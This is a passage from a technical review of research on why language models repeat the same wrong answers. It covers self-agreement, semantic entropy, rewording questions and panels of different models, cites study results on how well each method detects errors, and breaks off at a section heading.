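Tan and colleagues tested whether consistent errors become less of a problem as models grow, using nine open models, from Llama with 1 billion parameters to Qwen with 72 billion. They counted a wrong greedy answer as a consistent error if 15 samples from the same model at a temperature of 0.5 all had the same meaning as that answer.

On both trivia and science questions, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors but about as many consistent ones, or slightly more. Consistent errors therefore made up a larger share of their mistakes. As a model improves, its agreement with itself can thus become weaker evidence that it is right, unless its right answers become more consistent at the same pace.

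The temperature probably inflated these counts. If a model gives a wrong one-word answer with probability 0.8 and one other answer with probability 0.2, fifteen samples will all be wrong 3.5% of the time at temperature 1. At temperature 0.5, the probability of the wrong answer rises to 0.94, and all fifteen will be wrong 40% of the time. Some of the errors that Tan and colleagues counted as consistent would therefore have varied under the settings that Ding used. The temperature doesn't explain the trend with size, since it was the same for every model.

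Tan and colleagues then tested how well existing methods detect the two kinds of error in four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The scores are AUROCs, where 0.5 is no better than guessing:

| Method | Inconsistent errors | Consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Average probability of the answer's tokens | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
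| Classifier trained on the model's internal activity | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |

The result for semantic entropy follows almost directly from its definition, because an error repeated in every sample gets the best possible score. Some correct answers vary a little between samples and score worse, so the method can do worse than chance at separating correct answers from consistent errors.

The methods in the other three rows also did worse on consistent errors, which is more surprising because they don't compare samples. Asking a model whether its answer is true may help little if the error that produced the answer also leads the model to judge it true. The trained classifier held up best, and adding a second model's internal activity improved it further, but it requires access to a model's internals and graded examples to train on.

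### Consistent mistakes in medicine

*Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (Wind, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) measured how consistently 34 locally run models answered 200 multiple-choice radiology questions. Its confidence score is based on the entropy of repeated samples and reaches 100% when every sample picks the same option. When the models answered from memory, the score averaged 94.9% for right answers and 86.8% for wrong ones.

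A radiologist had marked which wrong options could lead to serious harm, such as a delayed diagnosis. When the models chose one of these options, their average score was 87.8%, slightly higher than for wrong answers in general. They chose a harmful option in 12.0% of cases, and in 8.0% of cases they did so with a score of at least 80%, a threshold that a hospital might reasonably choose. About two-thirds of the harmful errors would therefore have passed that threshold. Across models and test conditions, higher accuracy also tended to go with higher confidence on wrong answers.

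*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) makes the stronger-sounding claim that more consistent models are more prone to medical mistakes. However, it measures a different kind of consistency, namely whether a model endorses its own earlier work. In one test, a model writes an example of a concept such as triage and later judges whether the example is valid. A model that approves its own example counts as consistent even if the example is invalid.

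One study compared the consistency scores of ten models with how often each one repeated mistakes from a collection that doctors had checked. After adjustment for accuracy on a medical exam, a model's odds of repeating a mistake were about 12% higher for every 0.1 increase in consistency, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

This association holds only between models. When Mancoridis and Hitzig compared medical concepts within the same model, the relationship nearly disappeared (the coefficient fell from 1.12 to 0.15, p = 0.66). A hospital choosing between models could take the finding as a reason not to pick the most consistent one. But the finding is of very little help in deciding whether a given model should keep a particular answer, because that requires knowing which of the model's own answers are more likely to be wrong. Ten models are also a small sample, and Mancoridis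 and Hitzig acknowledge that a general tendency to say yes could account for part of the consistency score.

### Where consistent errors come from

Tan and colleagues suggest two causes but test neither: common misconceptions in the training data, and biases from fine-tuning on example answers. Other researchers have since found evidence for related explanations.

#### Associations in the training data

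A model can learn to make consistent errors from data that contains no false statements. Wang, Dong and colleagues demonstrated this in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025), using invented biographies of 20,000 people. They gave each person attributes such as a birth city and an employer, and controlled how often the surname determined an attribute, much as surnames ending in "-kov" often go with a Russian birthplace. They trained small models on half of the biographies, then asked the models about people who were not in the training data.

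Some detection methods could identify the model's made-up answers when surnames carried no information, but most failed when a surname determined the attribute 90% of the time. The model had learned a rule that usually works and applied it with confidence to people it had no information about. Models trained to answer "I don't know" about unfamiliar people did so less often as the association between surname and attribute grew stronger. Models with a billion parameters did no better than ones with 100 million.

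Because the researchers changed only the strength of the association, this is good evidence that associations can cause confident errors, at least in small models. They didn't use repeated sampling in this part of the study, but they did ask real models, including GPT-5, the same factual questions ten times. The models' answers were more consistent when the things named in the question and answer often appeared in the same Wikipedia articles.

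That second result fits the idea that a strong association can make a model repeat itself, but it is only a correlation and can't show that the association is the cause. Things that often appear together on Wikipedia also tend to be well known, and models may be more consistent about them for that reason.

#### Training after the model has learned to predict text

A "base model" has been trained to predict text but not yet trained further to be a useful assistant. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) found in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* that base models are well calibrated when they answer directly. Calibration here means that if a model gives its most common answer 70% of the time on each question in a group, that answer is right for about 70% of the questions.

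Nakkiran and colleagues attribute this to the first stage of training. Suppose a model gives its most common answer 70% of the time on questions where that answer is right only 60% of the time. It could predict the training text better by making that answer a little less likely. If the model can predict which answer it will probably give, this is an easy improvement, and training should already have found it. They proved that calibration is equivalent to having no such improvement left. They assume that training finds these improvements, and their experiments support that assumption.

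Later training often rewards answers that people prefer or that pass a test, which removes the penalty for being too sure. Many of the assistant models in the study were overconfident. The cleanest comparison was between three versions of Mistral-7B. The base version and one fine-tuned on example answers were both better calibrated than one also trained on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. This supports the view that preference training makes a model more confident in its answers without making them more accurate, though it is a single comparison on a small model.

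Ding offers the same explanation for gpt-4.1, which agreed with itself more than gpt-4.1-mini without being more accurate. But Ding didn't have access to the models before their later training, so can't identify the cause. The trend with size that Tan and colleagues found doesn't identify the cause either, because all nine of their models had been through this later training.

Both causes can operate in the same model. Nakkiran and colleagues' argument applies to questions whose right answers match the text the model learned from. If most of the training text on a question repeats a misconception, a base model can predict the text perfectly and still consistently give the wrong answer. Later training could also make errors consistent on other questions, where the base model's answers would have varied.

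### Where agreement does track accuracy

If a model is well calibrated, high agreement among its answers is strong evidence that they are right. If such a model is right on 60% of questions overall, then on the questions where it gives the same answer at least 95% of the time, no more than about 5% of those answers can be wrong. The odds of being right rise from 1.5 to at least 19, a likelihood ratio of nearly 13. Nakkiran and colleagues found good calibration in base models of all sizes, on trivia, difficult factual questions and mathematics.

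Few people use base models to answer questions, but some assistants also show the pattern. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024) describes a test in which researchers asked each model every short factual question in the SimpleQA set 100 times. For every model tested, more frequent answers were more likely to be right. For OpenAI's o1-preview, an answer's share of the samples roughly equaled its chance of being right. OpenAI had trained that model with reinforcement learning, so training after pretraining doesn't always ruin calibration.

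Reasoning can make a model appear underconfident. Nakkiran and colleagues found that when base models reasoned through school mathematics problems, the most common answer was almost always right, even though many samples disagreed with it. On harder mathematics problems, however, assistant models that reasoned were overconfident.

The number of possible answers explains some of these differences, since wrong answers tend to scatter more when there are many options. Ding's data fit this explanation. In all six conditions, self-agreement was more closely related to correctness on AIME, where the answer can be any whole number from 0 to 999, than on GPQA, which has four options.

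FinQA is an exception. Its answers are numbers, yet 83% of the errors had high agreement, a higher share than on any of the multiple-choice collections. One possible reason is that the questions require a model to pick the right figures from a table before calculating anything. A model that takes revenue from the wrong year, or misunderstands the question, can do the arithmetic correctly and get the same wrong number each time.

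A developer whose product handles several kinds of question should therefore fill in a separate table for each. Suppose a product covers two domains, and 90% of right answers in each have high agreement. In the first domain 5% of errors also have high agreement, and in the second 85% do, so the likelihood ratios are 18 and 1.06. If each domain contributes half of the errors, a single combined table gives a ratio of 2. Using that ratio, the model would give up too many right answers in the first domain and put too much weight on its agreement in the second, where agreement is almost no evidence that an answer is right.

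## Varying the question put to one model

A model can repeat a misconception when sampled again. In a small audit, *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) compared each wrong answer with three extra samples. All three agreed with the wrong answer on four of a DeepSeek model's nine errors and two of Claude Sonnet's eight.

Rewording the question changes the text the model starts from. If a wrong answer depends on how the user phrased the question, other phrasings should produce different answers, but if the model has learned the falsehood thoroughly, every phrasing will produce it.

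*SAC3* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) is an early statement of the method. In its example, a model answers "No" every time it is asked whether 3691 is prime, giving 7 and 13 as divisors in one sample and 7 and 19 in another. The same model correctly answers "Yes" when asked whether the only factors of 3691 are itself and one. A user who objected to the original answer would have been right, but new samples of the same question would have supported the model.

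### The procedure

Versions of the method differ in detail, but they share five steps:

1. A language model writes several rewordings of the question.
2. The software discards rewordings that ask something different or barely differ from the original.
3. The model under test answers each remaining version in a new conversation, once or several times.
4. The software groups the answers by meaning.
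5. It scores the agreement, for example with the majority share or semantic entropy.

The second step needs the most care. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) discarded a rewording if it shared at least 80% of its words with the original. They then had one model judge whether the two questions asked for exactly the same information, and a second model check that each question entailed the other.

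Grouping answers is also harder than with plain resampling, because the same word can mean different things in reply to different questions. "No" to "Does 3691 have any factors besides itself and one?" agrees with "Yes" to "Is 3691 prime?" SAC3 therefore compares whole question-and-answer pairs.

### Translation, option order and reversed questions

Shuffling the options of a multiple-choice question doesn't change its meaning. It exposes a model that tends to pick, say, the first option, but it can't expose a false belief about the subject.

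Translating a question can expose a misconception that the model picked up from English pages. If pages in the other language don't repeat it, the model may answer the two versions differently. Translation won't help if the misconception is common in both languages or the model carries it over from one to the other. Translating a question can also accidentally change its meaning, particularly where a technical term has no exact equivalent.

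A developer can also check an answer by asking the question in reverse. Suppose a model is asked who became British prime minister in 1957 and answers Anthony Eden. The developer then asks when Eden became prime minister, and the model correctly answers 1955. The two answers conflict, so the developer has reason to recheck the first, which should have been Harold Macmillan. A conflict shows that at least one answer is wrong but doesn't show which. The check can also raise false alarms, since a model may recall a fact in one direction but not the other.

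### How much rewording improves error detection

The SAC3 tests compared ten rewordings, each answered once, with ten samples of the original question. On questions about prime numbers, rewording raised GPT-3.5's AUROC from 0.66 to 0.99. That test was unusually easy because the correct answer was always "Yes" and the researchers had written the wrong answers themselves. On two sets of open questions, the AUROC rose from 0.74 to 0.81 and from 0.71 to 0.77. Zhang and colleagues found little improvement beyond five rewordings.

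Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Reformulation Entropy for Robust Hallucination Detection in QA Tasks*, applied the same idea to semantic entropy. Their method generates three rewordings of a question, samples eight answers to each and computes the entropy of all 24 together. It also changes the usual way of grouping answers by meaning, combining exact matches, a numerical measure of similarity and entailment. On TriviaQA, the full method raised the AUROC for Qwen3-14B from 0.817 to 0.887.

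Most of the gain across their tests came from the better sorting. They tried each change separately, with 500 questions from TriviaQA and 500 from SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages:

| Questions and model | Plain semantic entropy | Rewording only | Better sorting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, Qwen3-14B | 0.817 | 0.829 | 0.833 | 0.887 |
| TriviaQA, Llama3-8B | 0.828 | 0.840 | 0.870 | 0.871 |
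| SQuAD without passages, Qwen3-14B | 0.669 | 0.633 | 0.701 | 0.754 |
| SQuAD without passages, Llama3-8B | 0.766 | 0.751 | 0.800 | 0.806 |
| SQuAD with passages, Qwen3-14B | 0.533 | 0.575 | 0.706 | 0.705 |
| SQuAD with passages, Llama3-8B | 0.614 | 0.547 | 0.730 | 0.711 |

Rewording on its own helped in three cases and hurt in three. Adding it to the better sorting gained about 0.05 in two cases, both with Qwen3-14B answering from memory, and made little difference or hurt slightly in the rest. One likely reason is that different phrasings produce answers of different lengths and formats, which a crude sorting method wrongly counts as disagreement. A developer who adds rewordings to an existing semantic entropy check should test the sorting again.

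### Stable and unstable errors

How much rewording can help depends on how many of a model's errors change with the wording. In *Rethinking Hallucinations*, Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) measured this with 16 models and eight sets of multiple-choice questions. Depending on the set, they shuffled the answer options, shuffled the worked examples before the question, or paraphrased the text. They counted an answer as stable if two randomly chosen versions of the prompt had at least an 80% chance of producing the same choice.

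"Prompt multiplicity" refers to cases where different prompts produce similar overall accuracy but different answers to individual questions. On Med-HALT, a set of medical questions, Llama 2 13B Chat scored about 35% regardless of how the options were ordered, but it changed its choice at least once on 61% of the questions. Llama 3 8B Instruct had almost the same accuracy but changed its choice on only 31%. In one error that persisted across option orders, it recommended tetracycline, which has known risks in pregnancy, for a pregnant woman being tested for Lyme disease.

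Most errors on Med-HALT were unstable, while most errors on TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around popular misconceptions, were stable. This would fit with models guessing at obscure medical facts and repeating myths that appear often in their training data. But the researchers shuffled the answer options on Med-HALT and only the worked examples on TruthfulQA, which may explain some of the difference.

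The models are also old (the newest are Llama 3 models from 2024, and several date from 2021 to 2023), so the proportions may not hold for current ones. In the finance study, which used much newer models, 68.5% of the high-agreement errors were identical in every variant when questions were reworded.

Ganesh and colleagues also tested four common ways of detecting errors, including one that compares repeated samples, and concluded that these detectors track consistency rather than correctness. For each model, they compared a detector's average score on right answers with its average on wrong ones, and did the same for stable and unstable answers. They then tested whether each difference was significant across the 16 models (p < 0.05). With four detectors and three question sets, there were twelve tests of each kind. The difference between stable and unstable answers was significant in eleven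 of them, and the difference between right and wrong answers in six.

The phrase "rather than correctness" is therefore too strong, since the detectors picked up correctness half the time. All four detectors failed to do so on TruthfulQA, where most errors were stable.

### Errors that survive thirty paraphrases

Kim, Gal and colleagues (*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, October 2026) separated errors that some change of prompt corrects from errors that no change corrects. They took factual questions that Llama 3.1 8B or Gemma 3 12B had answered wrongly and asked each one in 30 paraphrases, with several wordings of the instructions and five sampling settings. They counted an error as recoverable if any combination produced the right answer.

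By this test, 62% of the errors were recoverable and 36% were never corrected. For the other 2%, the model never gave the right answer but expressed uncertainty at least once. The researchers assembled the questions to study these categories, so the percentages don't measure how often each kind of error occurs in ordinary use.

Even for a typical "recoverable" error, Gemma answered only 17% of the variants correctly and Llama only 13%, so a majority vote over the paraphrases would usually return a wrong answer. A developer can instead hope for a dissenting answer that prompts a closer look. If each rewording independently has a 15% chance of producing the right answer, at least one of five will do so 56% of the time, and at least one of ten 80% of the time. Kim and colleagues likewise found that about ten paraphrases were enough to classify most errors the same way as all 30 did.

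Adding the instruction "If uncertain, say: I don't know" cut the share of errors in the never-corrected category from 36% to 4% and raised the share with expressed uncertainty from 2% to 32%. A single "I don't know" under any of the tested conditions moved an error from one category to the other, so the models may still have given a confident wrong answer most of the time. Even so, a version of the question that allows "I don't know" seems like an easy addition to a set of rewordings. Before relying on it, a developer would need to know how often the model also says "I don't know" to questions it gets right, which this study's categories don't cover.

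Kim and colleagues call the errors that no change corrects "confabulations", and the recoverable ones "semantic illusions". In the *Nature* paper on semantic entropy, which shares an author (Yarin Gal) with theirs, "confabulation" means almost the opposite, a wrong answer that changes with the random seed. The two meanings overlap when a model gives a different wrong answer to every paraphrase, and semantic entropy could catch that error. If the model gives the same wrong answer every time, it is confabulating only in Kim and colleagues' newer sense.

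Faghih and colleagues found recoverable errors in larger models too. They turned random sampling off, so only the wording could change the answer. Of the questions GPT-4.1 failed to answer correctly as first worded, it answered 20% on SimpleQA and 45% on TruthfulQA correctly under at least one paraphrase. The TruthfulQA result suggests that even whether a model repeats a popular misconception can depend on wording. Ganesh and colleagues found stable errors on TruthfulQA, but their older models chose from fixed options and saw the same question text each time, so the two results don't conflict.

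Voting over the paraphrases hardly changed accuracy. On TruthfulQA, the vote corrected 13.5% of GPT-4.1's wrong answers but overturned 5.8% of its right ones. Because the model started with many more right answers than wrong ones, its accuracy fell from 76.3% to 75.1%.

Faghih and colleagues also had models paraphrase a question and then answer it with the paraphrases in view. They report that this produced more correct answers in six of seven models. But in several of the six, it mainly turned refusals into wrong answers. GPT-3.5's correct answers rose from 9% to 12%, while its wrong ones rose from 40% to 68%. For a system that has to decide when to hold firm, the gain in correct answers does not justify so many more wrong ones.

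### Training a model to vary its answers

A developer who controls the model's training can also fine-tune it for diversity. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (Li, Dai and Li, July 2026) starts from the errors that semantic entropy misses. On SQuAD, about 12% of the wrong answers from Llama 3 8B Instruct were identical in all ten runs.

They trained models to phrase answers in more varied ways. One method shows the model several phrasings of the same correct answer, and the other trains it to prefer a varied set of phrasings to a repetitive one. Neither method trains the model to change the meaning of its answers. They hope that as the phrasing varies, the model will keep the meaning of an answer it has learned well but will switch to other answers when it holds one only weakly.

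The results partly support this. The researchers set the entropy threshold to pass 80% of right answers. Training on several phrasings cut the share of wrong answers that also passed from 33.7% to 19.0% on NQ-Open, a set of questions people had typed into Google, and from 30.3% to 22.4% on SQuAD. Training also worked better than trying to get more variety by changing only the sampling settings, including raising the temperature.

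However, training on several phrasings lowered Llama's accuracy on TriviaQA from 69% to 61%. Preference training kept accuracy at about 69% and still raised the AUROC there from 0.778 to 0.816, so it looks like the better choice for that model. Some gains also came without varied phrasings. On NQ-Open, ordinary fine-tuning raised Llama's AUROC from 0.676 to 0.745, more than training on several phrasings did (0.711).

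Li and colleagues report that a trained model's entropy also helps predict errors in the original model's answers. A developer could therefore use the original model for answering and the trained one only for checking. This check would still miss wrong answers that stay consistent after the training.

### What agreement across wordings adds

When a model gives the same answer to well-made rewordings of a question, a developer can largely rule out one unlucky phrasing as the cause, but the answer may still come from an error that persists however the question is worded.

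Rewording the question can raise the limit on the likelihood ratio. In the earlier made-up case, 70% of right answers and 35% of wrong ones never varied, so the ratio could not exceed 2. Suppose rewording changes two-fifths of those steady wrong answers and one-tenth of the steady right ones. Then 63% of right answers and 21% of wrong ones remain steady, and the limit rises to 3. If rewording changed the same fraction of both, the limit would stay at 2.

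Faghih and colleagues' figures allow a rough estimate for a real model. On TruthfulQA, 77% of GPT-4.1's right answers stayed right in every wording, and 46% of its other answers kept the same grade throughout (wrong, or not attempted). Agreement across wordings therefore multiplied the odds of being right by at least 1.7. The true ratio may be higher, because different wrong answers received the same grade and so counted as agreement. The minimum is within the range of 1.2 to 2.3 found in the earlier studies of agreement, which suggests that rewording alone doesn't make agreement strong evidence.

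### How the check goes wrong

Rewording a question can change its meaning. If "Which country produced the most rice?" becomes "Which country supplied the most rice to the world?", a model could reasonably answer India, the largest exporter. The check would then cast doubt on a correct answer.

Even careful filtering misses some rewordings that change a question's meaning. People who reviewed about 1,250 of Faghih and colleagues' filtered pairs agreed that the two questions had the same meaning in 92% to 98% of cases, depending on the question set. If 5% of rewordings change the meaning, a set of ten has a 40% chance of containing at least one. A rule that requires all ten answers to match would therefore reject many right answers, and it helps to read the wording that produced a different answer before drawing a conclusion from it.

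The opposite mistake is to use rewordings that are too alike. Replacing "Which country" with "What country" is little different from drawing another sample, so agreement between the two adds almost no evidence. This is why Faghih and colleagues limited the number of shared words, and Tong and colleagues discarded rewordings that were too similar to the original or too different from it.

The most misleading mistake is to keep only the rewordings whose answers agree. Software might discard an unusual answer on the assumption that the rewording changed the question. Suppose a model wrongly answers "India" to 70% of the ways of asking about rice production. About ten of 15 rewordings will get that answer, and if the software discards the others, the developer will see ten out of ten. The developer can prevent this by choosing the rewordings before the model answers any of them and counting every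 answer.

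## Asking other models

When a model gives the same wrong answer however a question is worded, the error probably comes from its training. Another company's model has different weights and has learned from partly different data, so it may not make the same error. If OpenAI's model and Google's both answer that China produced the most rice, two sources appear to have confirmed each other.

How much evidence a second model's agreement adds depends on how often the two models make the same mistakes. Both have learned from much of the same public web, including its misconceptions, so they could share many mistakes.

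### How often two models make the same mistake

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models' answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards, Stanford's Helm and one run by Hugging Face. For each pair of models, they measured how often both chose the same wrong option when both were wrong. On Helm the average was 60%, compared with 33% if each model had chosen at random among the three wrong options. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, the average was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

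Models from the same company or with the same underlying architecture agreed more often on wrong answers. More accurate models did too, even when they came from different companies. On Helm, the researchers' regression predicts that two models of average accuracy from different companies will choose the same option on 60% of the questions both miss, and on about 74% if both are one standard deviation more accurate than average. One pair, from Google and a company called Writer, chose the same option on 99.9% of the questions both missed, though the researchers knew of no public connection between the two models.

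Wrong answers can match more often than random choice would predict even without shared training, because people who write multiple-choice tests include wrong options that look right. Two students who have never met may pick the same one. Shared training therefore doesn't explain all of the 60%, but a shared wrong answer is equally misleading to a developer whatever its cause.

Tan and colleagues report a much smaller overlap. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B repeated the same wrong answer in every sample. They conclude that consistent errors are often specific to one model.

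The two findings are closer than 60% and 9.6% suggest, because the percentages have different denominators. Kim, Garg and colleagues counted only questions that both models got wrong. Tan and colleagues counted all of the first model's consistent errors, including those on questions that the second model, which was five times larger, answered correctly. They also required the second model to repeat the error in every sample. Their questions had no answer options, so a second model that erred could give any wrong answer instead of one of three wrong options.

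Suppose the second model gets half of these questions wrong, gives the first model's wrong answer in 40% of those cases, and repeats that answer in every sample for half of the matches. It then shares 10% of the first model's consistent errors, although the two models agree on 40% of the questions that both miss.

The kind of figure Tan and colleagues report is more useful to a developer, because it measures how many of the first model's errors a second model would catch. But their 9.6% comes from a single pair of models, and the second was much stronger than the first. The two strong models in the finance study shared more, very roughly 18% of each one's high-agreement errors.

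Models' wrong answers can overlap substantially even when they answer in free text. Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) found in *Consensus is Not Verification* that models gave the same wrong answer on 53% of the mathematics problems that several of them got wrong.

They also tested whether models agree when there is no right answer. They showed models 10,000 strings of 32 random characters and told them to choose A, B, C or D each time. Some pairs of models agreed more often than chance would explain, scoring up to 0.35 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Shared knowledge can't explain this, so the models must also share habits, perhaps choosing a letter that appears in the string. The test doesn't show how much such habits contribute to errors on real questions, where models can also use what they know.

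*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions that legal experts had checked. On average, the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. If this is the share of failing models that chose the most popular wrong option, it isn't comparable with the 60% on Helm, because such a share is 100% whenever only one model fails and at least 50% when two do.

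Models' errors can also look more correlated than they are. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting website Metaculus, all with outcomes that were already known. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 that Spiro cites for human forecasters. Spiro concludes that the three models amount to a single oracle with some noise.

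However, Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, counting "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0. All three models are scored against the same outcomes, which is enough to make their errors correlate. Suppose that 40% of events happen, and that forecasters who know nothing about any of them each forecast 40% plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Their errors would have a correlation of 0.86 even without a common bias. Better evidence of a common bias is that all three models overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 points on average.

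### Whether a vote beats the best model

A common way to use a panel of different models is to ask them all the same question and take a majority vote. The vote helps less when their errors are correlated. *Distilling Reasoning Traces into Advisory Prompts for Software Engineering Tasks* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.41 between two models' errors on coding tasks, and most other studies find averages between 0.3 and 0.5. Chen measured a much higher correlation, 0.80, among repeated samples of one model, so a second model usually adds more than a second sample. But by Kish's formula, a correlation of 0.4 limits a panel of any size to 2.5 effective votes.

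Kohli had nine models from seven model families read pairs of sentences and judge whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The majority vote was right on 72.0% of 1,000 questions, and the best single model on 71.8%. On two related tests, the best model beat the vote by 6.5 and 2.5 points. Kohli also tried giving more weight to the more accurate models and using another standard statistical method, but these closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent models would have achieved.

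On questions about Colombian law, the vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, about ten points better than the average member but six points worse than the best one, Gemini 3.1 Pro. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, so the vote missed an available right answer on about 14% of them.

Donghwan Kim (2026), in *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?*, tested every combination of three models from a pool of 30 on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions from many subjects. The vote beat the best of the three models in 10% of the 4,060 combinations. This test is a little unfair to voting, because Kim picked the best model using the same questions as the comparison. When Kim picked the best model on half the questions and compared it with the vote on the other half, the vote won 19% of the time.

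One reason for these results is that two weaker models can outvote a stronger one even if their errors are only partly correlated. Chen found that, on a difficult set of questions, voting among three models of unequal quality scored an average of ten points below the best of the three. Chen also found that voting among three different models of similar accuracy scored an average of 2.7 points higher than voting among three samples from the best of them. The gain was smaller, and not statistically significant, on the mathematics problems in MATH-500.

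Denisov-Blanch and colleagues tested voting on yes-or-no questions about facts, common sense and future events, and on some from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult expert questions. They drew 25 samples from each of five open models and also pooled all 125 votes. None of their five ways of combining answers consistently beat a single sample. Raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1.0 changed a model's majority answer only 2.9% of the time.

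These tests could easily have missed a gain of a few points, since three of the sets had 100 questions each and the fourth had only 35. The researchers also argue that aggregation works in mathematics because a verifier can filter out wrong answers, not because agreement is a sign of truth. That can't be the whole explanation, since Wang and colleagues' majority vote raised PaLM's score on school mathematics by 18 points without a verifier, probably because the wrong answers differed from one another.

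*SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026) reports the best result for a panel. Models read a product description and judged whether a claim about the product, such as "colour: silver", was correct, incorrect or impossible to determine. Seven models with three prompts each made 21 judges. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.36, so by Kish's formula the panel was worth only 2.6 effective votes, not much more than Kohli's. Its majority vote still scored 95.2%, compared with 92.1% for the best single judge.

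The way the researchers built the answer key probably exaggerates the panel's lead. An expert checked the products on which the panel disagreed with the label from the software that had generated them. For the other 89%, the researchers accepted the shared label as correct, so the panel could not be marked wrong. An audit of 400 of these labels found 12 mistakes, which implies that the key wrongly marks the panel correct on about 2% of all products. Correcting this would lower the panel's score to about 93%. A judge that had correctly disagreed with the label on half of those products would keep its score of 92.1%, leaving the panel one point ahead.

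The panel still did about as well as its best member or better, unlike most of the other panels. The task may explain this. The description usually contains what a judge needs, so many errors are likely to be misreadings, which vary more between models than learned falsehoods do.

In SynthAVE, three models with one prompt each were right 91.8% of the time on average, while one model with three prompts was right 89.9%. The prompts changed the instructions but kept the product description the same, so this isn't quite a test of rewording. Still, the result suggests that a developer who wants three answers should get them from three models.

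### What unanimity among models is worth

When a user objects, the system already has an answer and must estimate how likely that answer is to be wrong. A panel of models can help even if its vote is no more accurate than its best member, as long as they agree more often on right answers than on wrong ones.

Kohli's nine models were unanimous on 319 of the 1,000 questions, and 90.9% of those answers were right. If their errors had been independent, 99.99% would have been right. When at least one model disagreed, the majority was right 63.1% of the time. By the same calculation used for self-agreement, unanimity multiplied the odds of being right by 3.9 and disagreement divided them by 1.5.

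A similar rough calculation is possible for the other two panels. On Colombian law, all 15 models were right on 95 questions and all were wrong on five. Even if they all gave the same wrong answer to each of those five, 95% of their unanimous answers were right. On the product data, the auditor checked 100 unanimous answers and found no errors, though the true error rate could still be as high as about 3%.

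| Panel | Majority answer right | Share of questions with a unanimous answer | Right when unanimous | Unanimity multiplies the odds by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli, nine models, sentence pairs | 72% | 32% | 91% | 3.9 |
| Manrique and colleagues, 15 models, Colombian law | 84% | 31% to 33% | at least 95% | at least 3.5 |
| Scarinci and colleagues, 21 judges, product data | about 93% | 36% | at least 97% | at least 2.5 |

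These ratios are higher than the 1.2 to 2.3 for single models agreeing with themselves. Unanimity among different models therefore looks like better evidence, though it is still far weaker than a count of 9, 15 or 21 votes suggests. It is also less common, as each panel was unanimous on only about a third of the questions.

The table doesn't show how much a panel adds when the first model has already given the same answer ten times. Those ten samples have ruled out most of the careless slips, which other models would be unlikely to repeat. The remaining errors are ones the first model has learned, and other models may have learned them too. A panel could then add less evidence than the table suggests, which is a reason to measure its effect on questions where the first model is consistent.

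Kohli's questions may also make models look more alike than they would on plain facts. Kohli deliberately included many sentence pairs that human annotators disagreed about, and the answer key is the majority view of 100 annotators. All nine models missed the key's answer on 51 questions, often by choosing "contradiction", perhaps partly because they read the word more strictly than most people do. But ambiguity doesn't fully explain the similarity, since the nine models were still worth only 2.7 votes on the questions where at least 80% of annotators agreed.

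Kohli estimates that human annotators would supply 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes on the three tests, about twice as many as the models. The estimate is based on ten labels drawn at random from the pool for each question, not on the same ten people answering every question. The answer key also favours people, because it counts a misreading as correct if most annotators share it.

Most developers will ask one other model rather than nine. In Kohli's averages, when one model is right, another is also right about 80% of the time, and when one is wrong, another is also wrong 59% of the time. The published figures don't include how often two wrong models choose the same label, but it must be between half of those cases (if they pick at random between the two wrong labels) and all of them. Agreement between two models then multiplies the odds that the first is right by 1.4 to 2.7, and disagreement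 divides them by 2.1 to 3.6.

### Questions that every model gets wrong

A larger panel can't help on questions where none of its members has the right answer. The share of such questions, which Chen calls β, can be called the all-wrong rate. No vote or other method of choosing among the models' answers can be right more often than 100% minus this rate.

Chen tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 problems from MATH-500. Every model failed the same 17 problems (5.2%). Standard statistical models that use only the correlations between pairs of language models predicted 2.1% to 2.3%. Their predictions were accurate for panels of two but got worse as panels grew. Chen's proof about pairwise correlations allows for this kind of gap.

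Seventeen problems is a small number, so the true rate could be anywhere from 3.0% to 8.1%. Mistakes in the answer key or the grading could also account for some of them. Chen had to regrade all the models after an early version of the grader misread the longer answers.

When every model gets a question wrong, the models may still disagree with each other. On the 51 questions that all of Kohli's models missed, the models gave the same wrong label 29 times and split between the two wrong labels 22 times. In those 22 cases, the disagreement would have given a developer some warning. Free-text answers can be wrong in more ways, so such disagreement should be more common with them.

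Multiple-choice tests can hide questions that no model in a panel can answer, because with four options and dozens of models, at least one is likely to guess correctly. When graduate-level science questions from GPQA offered four options, the share that all of Chen's models got wrong was close to zero. Chen then removed the options from 79 of the questions and had the models write their own answers, and all the models got the same ten wrong (12.7%). A developer whose users ask open questions should therefore test a panel on open questions too.

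### Detectors that use a second model

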